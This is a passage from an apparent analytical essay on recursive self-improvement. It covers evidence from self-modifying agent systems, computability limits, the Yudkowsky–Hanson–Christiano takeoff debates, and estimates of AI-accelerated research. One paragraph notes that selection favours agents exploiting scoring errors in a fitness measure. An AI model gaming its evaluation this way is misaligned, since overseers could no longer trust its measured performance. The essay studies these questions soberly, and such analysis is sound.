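The first run had also ended at 0.778, so all of these searches may have been close to the best that such rewrites could achieve on those tasks. A better improver would then have had little room to show its advantage. New tasks would have helped with this, and so would more runs, but those are expensive. If the final scores of repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.01 and the true advantage were 0.005, a reliable test would need about 60 runs with each agent. At about four days per run, that is 480 days of running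 time. (Both values are assumptions, since three runs say little about the spread.)

### A rising score without a better improver

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) found no sign in the Darwin Gödel Machine's public logs that better agents make better edits. On SWE-bench, better parents did not make larger improvements to their children, and the average gain per edit fell by 2.1 percentage points for every ten generations. The system had done better when its agents edited themselves than when the first agent made every edit, which had looked like evidence that better agents do make better edits.

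A typical edit fixed about seven tasks and broke about six. Edits fixed the failure that had prompted them 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 11.6 per cent for other failures. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it does not support the idea that the agents were diagnosing their own faults.

Selection can still raise the score. He estimates that the true effects of the edits had a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. If ten edits have an average effect of zero and that much spread, the best of them will typically add almost ten points. He simulated the whole system, assuming that the edits had an average effect of zero. The best agent in the simulated runs typically reached 51 per cent, and the best real agent reached 50 per cent. The rising score can therefore be explained without any improvement in the editor, although this doesn't prove that the edits were useless on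 average.

The share of edits that produced a working agent did improve, from 43 per cent in the first half of the SWE-bench run to 55 per cent in the second. When the first agent made all the edits, the share fell from 42 to 23 per cent, perhaps because the programs it had to edit looked less and less like its own. Self-editing therefore has an advantage, but it is limited because the share cannot exceed 100 per cent, which is about 2.3 times its starting level.

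### How the other systems do on these tests

No system described so far has shown a second search that was faster under fair conditions and a third that was faster again:

- The original form of population-based training and FIRE PBT find schedules that later runs can reuse, but nobody used such a schedule to speed up the search for the next one.
- Capture the Flag and AlphaStar's league produced strong players under rules that people had written, and the players did not help to choose better rules.
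- PB2 and BG-PBT predict good settings from results collected during a run, and the published tests do not carry that knowledge into a second search.
- Xu and colleagues reused PBPT's final settings only for learners that trained separately and did not search any further.
- PopuLoRA's teachers and students made one another's training more useful, while the rules for breeding and replacing them stayed the same.
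- LLMZERO found a schedule that partly carried over to new questions, but the agent that found it did not change.
- DiscoRL found a learning rule that works in unfamiliar environments, but did not use that rule to find a better one.
- The ten optimisers sped up while training one another, but without a control run under a fixed trainer.
- VeLO failed at the first step, because it diverged when it tried to train a full copy of itself.
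- The Huxley-Gödel Machine compared ways of selecting agents, not early and late editors.
- Hyperagents produced an improver that did far better than the original on a new task, but there was no third search.
- RSI-Opt's evolved instructions helped two other language models on new tasks, but nobody used them to evolve the next set of instructions.

### Can theory set a limit?

In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) examines what an agent can gain by rewriting its solver, its evaluator and even the program that does the rewriting, whatever method it uses. Lu shows that if the agent always ends up with a program that gives an answer, that program can solve only problems that were already computable with the resources available. For instance, no amount of self-revision lets an ordinary computer decide for every possible program whether that program will eventually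 stop.

This limit ignores time and memory. A program that solves a problem in a second and one that needs a million years belong to the same class, so an agent could become much more useful while staying in that class. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) interprets a result of this kind as ruling out the leap in capability that many accounts of self-improvement assume. That goes further than Lu's paper, which states that it does not limit the amount or rate of practical improvement.

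Lu's other main result concerns when an agent can safely stop consulting a teacher. Suppose the agent must learn a yes-or-no rule about whole numbers that depends on their last three binary digits. Two possible rules are:

- answer yes if exactly one of the last two digits is 1,
- answer yes if the third digit from the end is 1.

In binary, 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110. Both rules give no for 3 and yes for 5 and 6, so an agent that has asked about these numbers cannot tell which rule is right. Asking about 1, or 001, would show which, because the first rule gives yes and the second gives no. A set of questions that separates all the candidates is easy to find here, but Lu proves that no general method can find one for arbitrary programs, even if there are only two.

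A good test score is therefore not a guarantee. In one of Lu's experiments, agents stopped consulting the teacher once their predictions seemed stable. In 193 of 600 trials they stopped too early, with an error rate above the 2 per cent target. A selector that compares agents on a fixed set of tasks faces a similar risk, though more testing can often reduce it.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) calls a loop closed to the extent that one family of models produces the training targets, the evidence of improvement and the judgements, with no independent check on what is correct. Models in such a loop can increasingly agree with one another without being right.

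Self-play is not closed in this sense. AlphaZero generated all of its games itself, but the rules of chess determined who won. Similarly, when language models set one another programming problems, the Python interpreter determines whether their solutions work. Such a system can learn things nobody told it, even if people contribute hardly any data.

The argument matters more for tasks without an outside check, where the evaluator would have to improve along with the agent. Little experimental evidence exists on such tasks. Tan and colleagues counted 55 working improvement loops in 22 fields, and 53 of them were in fields where the work can be checked by running software tests, running simulations or reproducing a known result.

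## What does this evidence mean for arguments about recursive self-improvement?

Long before anyone built a population of learning agents, people argued that self-improving machines would improve at an accelerating rate. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) described a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

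That conclusion needs more than the ability to design a better machine, because improvements that keep shrinking may add up to only a limited gain. The philosopher David Chalmers calls the missing step the proportionality thesis, which holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

### Returns on reinvested intelligence

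An AI could use its abilities to get more computing power or write better algorithms, which would increase its abilities further. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how large the return on such an investment is, and illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron could split a uranium atom and release more neutrons. If one neutron leads on average to *k* neutrons in the next generation, and *k* is below 1, the total is

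1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

The sum is 2 for *k* = 0.5, 10 for *k* = 0.9 and 100 for *k* = 0.99. If *k* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. The same formula applies if an improvement of one point always lets an AI find *k* further points.

In Fermi's reactor, *k* was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because some of the neutrons emerged with a delay. With the same *k* and no delayed neutrons, doubling would still have taken about 1,160 generations, but the generations would have been so much shorter that the number doubled every tenth of a second. Ord emphasises an AI's generation time for the same reason.

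Yudkowsky describes three positions on the value of *k* for AI:

- *Below 1.* Many problems require exponentially more computation for each equal gain in performance, so reinvestment achieves little. If *w* units of work produce a gain of ln *w*, 1,000 units produce 6.908. Adding that gain to the original 1,000 units raises the next result only to 6.915.
- *Slightly above 1.* The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, although it is full of intelligent people who reinvest what they gain. AI would gradually speed this up, and no single AI would matter much beside billions of people.
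- *Far above 1.* Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to produce *Homo erectus* from *Australopithecus*. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or rewrite the brain's basic algorithms, as an AI could.

Yudkowsky defends the last position, though he calls this version of the evolutionary comparison heavily oversimplified. The evidence it gives about *k* is also indirect, because it concerns how hard it was for evolution to produce better brains rather than how hard it is for a brain to design a better one.

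### What AlphaGo Zero added to the debate

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, or "foom". Hanson thought that progress depended mostly on accumulated knowledge and specialised components from many companies, and less on a clever new design.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, presented in October 2017, learned Go without any human games and passed human level after three days of self-play. Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence for his side of the debate. The program had done better without centuries of human Go knowledge. A single company had got far ahead with a fairly simple design. And within about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human.

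Self-play changed AlphaGo Zero's weights, but DeepMind's engineers had designed the new network and training method, so none of this speed came from a program that redesigned itself. Yudkowsky acknowledges this. His 2008 argument was mostly about self-improvement, and he concluded from AlphaGo Zero that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". The episode is therefore evidence that AI can progress quickly in one field, but it provides no estimate of *k*.

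Yudkowsky also anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn everything by playing. He answered that people still needed centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. He challenged his opponents to openly state their assumption that even a very fast AI could not quickly learn some essential facts about the real world.

Hanson replied that the real question was whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another of computer science's simple, general tools that beat people at narrow tasks, such as sorting lists. Most useful software combines many such tools, and the main difficulty is managing the resulting complexity. He added that neither view could easily be proven wrong.

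Hanson's reply weakens the inference from Go to the economy, but it doesn't explain why the knowledge of generations of Go players was unnecessary. Language models have since provided a broader test. They handle many kinds of task with one general design, as Yudkowsky would expect, but they learn from a huge amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge.

### Christiano's case for gradual change

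Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, revived some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he has since taken over from Hanson as the main defender of gradual change. His central argument is that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly less capable one, which will already transform the economy.

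Even "gradual" change would still be fast under Christiano's test, which is whether world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas output growing at 3 per cent a year takes 23 years to double.

An obvious objection is that human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build reactors. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas companies try to make AI useful at every stage. By similar reasoning, he expects AI to be mediocre at self-improvement before it is very good at it.

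Yudkowsky objects that a tiny change in *k* can make an enormous difference. At 0.999, an initial gain grows a thousandfold in total and then stops, while at 1.001 it doubles every 693 generations without end. But how much warning people would get depends on how fast *k* rises. If it rose slowly from 0.5 to 0.99, the total return on each improvement would grow from 2 to 100 before *k* reached 1, and people would probably notice. If one discovery raised it from 0.5 to 1.1, they would have no such warning.

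Christiano originally gave a 30 per cent chance that the one-year doubling would come first. A later comment, apparently his, under *a slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an estimate of 40 to 50 per cent, with nearly all of that probability on scenarios close to the boundary.

### An argument from populations that play themselves

Yudkowsky and Christiano's dispute doesn't depend on how an AI trains. An argument that populations of self-playing agents lead to recursive self-improvement would need five premises:

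1. Self-play supplies as much training signal as the agents can use.
2. Gains in learning carry over to new tasks.
3. The fitness measure still picks out the better agents after they have outgrown the original tests.
4. Improvements do not become harder to find faster than the agents become better at finding them.
5. Computing power and time for experiments do not hold the process back.

If all five are true, each search produces learners that make the next search faster. Otherwise, the agents may still improve, but the gains shrink or depend on something they do not supply, such as new chips or human judgement.

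### Can self-play always supply something to learn?

AlphaZero never ran short of well-matched games, and populations of language models can generate programming problems in much the same way.

However, self-play can only reveal what follows from the rules of the environment. A chess program could play a billion games without learning whether a drug is toxic. Even within a game, agents can run out of things to learn. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses draw every time, so they learn nothing from further games. A language model that sets its own problems may also drift towards easy ones, as Creus Castanyer and colleagues observed.

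Splitting that model into a teacher and a student was enough to prevent the drift, and simulators can make other subjects more like games. But what the agents learn is only as accurate as the simulator. If the simulator gets a floor's friction wrong, a simulated robot will learn to walk on a floor with the wrong friction. More practice will not correct the error, so someone has to measure the friction of a real floor.

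### Do gains in learning carry over?

Recursive self-improvement depends on a learned improver also working when it is applied to itself. The most encouraging results are that DiscoRL's learning rule worked in games that were not used to discover it, and that the evolved improver in *Hyperagents* helped with a kind of task that was new to it. However, VeLO trained ordinary networks very well but diverged when it had to train a copy of itself, which is the most discouraging result.

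More varied training may help, as it did for DiscoRL. But each improvement changes the system to be improved next, so the improver faces a somewhat unfamiliar task each time.

Recursive self-improvement does not require gains that carry over to everything, though. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. A feedback loop needs only the narrow kind. AI could therefore accelerate in algorithm design, programming and mathematics while progressing slowly in messier fields. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

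### Does the fitness measure stay informative?

In a game, a selector can let two agents play each other, however good they are. With a fixed set of tasks, it becomes harder to tell agents apart as they approach a perfect score. The table shows how many independent trials it takes for the expected difference to reach two standard errors:

| Comparison | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| One agent beats the other in 55% of games | 400 games |
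| One agent solves 90% of tasks, the other 95% | 220 tasks each |
| One agent solves 98% of tasks, the other 99% | 1,180 tasks each |
| One agent solves 99.8% of tasks, the other 99.9% | 11,980 tasks each |

In each of the last three rows, the better agent makes half as many errors as the other, but detecting this takes more tasks from one row to the next. The 400 games are enough at any skill level, as long as better play is still possible. But they show only which agent wins when the two play each other, and the loser may do better against all other opponents.

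Selection also favours agents that exploit errors in the measure, so a more powerful search needs a more accurate measure. If one candidate in a thousand exploits a scoring error, a search that tries ten candidates has about a 1 per cent chance of including such an agent, while one that tries 10,000 is almost certain to.

AlphaStar's exploiters showed that agents can produce new tests to replace old ones. An exploiter in StarCraft II doesn't need a human judge, because the game determines whether its strategy wins. But if an agent claims to have found a flaw in another agent's research plan, someone has to decide whether the flaw is real.

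### Do improvements become too hard to find?

The evidence from other industries is against this premise. Cunningham and colleagues express this evidence as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 per cent. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, a 1 per cent increase in the level of technology raises the output of new improvements by well under 1 per cent if the number of researchers stays the same, so steady progress has required more and more researchers. Estimates of the elasticity for software and AI algorithms are also below 1.

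Those estimates leave out the effect at issue, because the researchers' own abilities did not improve with the technology. Cunningham and colleagues add that effect to the condition for acceleration:

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

In the sum *a* + *bc*, *a* is the direct effect of better algorithms on further algorithmic progress, *b* is the effect of AI capabilities on that progress, and *c* is the effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities. As an invented example, suppose *a* is 0.4 and *c* is 2. If *b* is 0.2, the sum is 0.8 and growth slows down. If *b* rises to 0.4, the sum is 1.2 and growth speeds up. Even if AI did all the research, growth would not be guaranteed to speed up, because *a*, *b* and *c* could still be too small. This contradicts Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

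The condition may also hold only for a while. Suppose that training a model involves two steps that take 50 machine-hours each, and AI can improve only the second. Cutting that step to 5 machine-hours reduces the total from 100 to 55, and cutting it to half a machine-hour reduces the total to 50.5. However good the AI becomes at this step, the total can't fall below 50, half of what it was. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary growth spurts because AI will probably help more with some parts of training than with others.

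### Do computing power and time hold the process back?

AlphaGo Zero's three days of training suggest that experiments can be quick, and better algorithms reduce the computing each one needs. But training an agent to play a game takes little computing compared with training a large language model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into experiments and only 10 per cent into final training runs. If research needs that much experimentation, adding a million clever AI researchers would mostly leave more experiments waiting for computers.

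Some better algorithms may also be useful only with more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power for training. With *T* fixed at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles the capability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing.

Past algorithmic progress seems to have helped large training runs more than small ones. But researchers may have looked for methods that suit large computers because they expected their computing power to grow. If it stopped growing, they might look for different methods and find them.

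More capable AI can also earn money to buy chips, which creates a second feedback loop. This loop is slower because it involves factories, power supplies and local politics. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, two of the paper's authors say that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

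### Why games are a favourable case

Games have exact rules, cheap trials and a clear winner. The rules make it possible to generate experience without collecting data, cheap trials let a selector compare many agents, and a clear winner gives it a reliable measure of fitness. Some research tasks share all three features, but others share hardly any:

| Task | Exact rules? | Cheap trials? | Clear winner? |
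|---|---|---|---|
| Playing Go | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Making a known calculation run faster | Yes, the answer must stay the same | Usually | Yes, the shorter running time |
| Proving a stated theorem in a formal language | Yes | Often | A valid proof is easy to check, but not whether the theorem matters |
| Choosing settings for a small network | Mostly | Fairly | Yes, apart from noise |
| Designing a network for the largest language models | Partly | No | Often only after a large training run |
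| Choosing which research question to pursue | No | No | Perhaps not for years |

Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making models run more efficiently, and less with designing new architectures. The results from self-playing populations are therefore most relevant to the upper rows of the table. For the lower rows, they provide little evidence about whether a selector could tell a better researcher from a worse one.

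### Measurements of AI research

Companies now use language-model agents in the research that produces the next models. Evidence about this use is relevant to arguments about recursive self-improvement, but not directly to population-based training, because these agents mostly help human researchers instead of copying and altering one another.

METR warns in its note that people use the term "recursive self-improvement" in different ways. Some apply it to any case of AI helping to improve AI, while others require faster-than-exponential growth or full autonomy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* associates full recursive self-improvement with systems that can build their own successors. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing.

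They collected most of the figures below. The last comes from an OpenAI chart that the programmer Simon Willison discussed in September. Willison (2026) suspects that access to a new model caused the steep rise in late July.

| Period | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 to mid-2026 | Anthropic | Engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive |
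| April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers in 64% of comparisons of research decisions, up from 50% for models of 2025 |
| Early 2026 | METR | Technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive |
| Six months to July 2026 | OpenAI | The share of research computing used to run internal coding agents grew 100-fold |
| February to August 2026 | OpenAI | The median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing to about $600 |

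None of these figures measures how much faster AI improves as a result. More code is not necessarily better code, and spending is a cost, not a measure of progress. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. The comparison of research decisions is more relevant, but choosing well is only one part of research.

To estimate the strength of the feedback loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

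- *The return on research.* Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level, has roughly tripled every year, and so has research effort. That gives a return of 1.
- *The effect of better AI on research effort.* This is the least certain quantity.
- *The effect of better algorithms on AI.* They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points, which corresponds to a value of 6.5 in their model.

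The product exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive than Opus 4.7 did. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. If AI has made them four times as productive since then, the gain per point is 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9 per cent, which is below the 15 per cent needed. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they seem to be getting stronger.

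That conclusion depends on very uncertain inputs. They also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when one counts every stage of training. With research effort still tripling every year, their formula gives these values for the strength of the loop:

| Productivity gain over the 16 points | Efficiency triples every year | Efficiency grows tenfold every year |
|---|---|---|
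| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds 1. Even that estimate may be too high, because research also needs computing power for experiments, which more productive engineers don't supply. Research effort has probably grown faster since coding agents arrived, which would lower the estimated return on research. But the calculation averages over 16 points, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

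Forecasts vary about as much. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR pilot study gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines hardware with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, gave it 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is about autonomy and METR's is about speed, so both could be right, because an AI might build its successor alone but take as long as people do.
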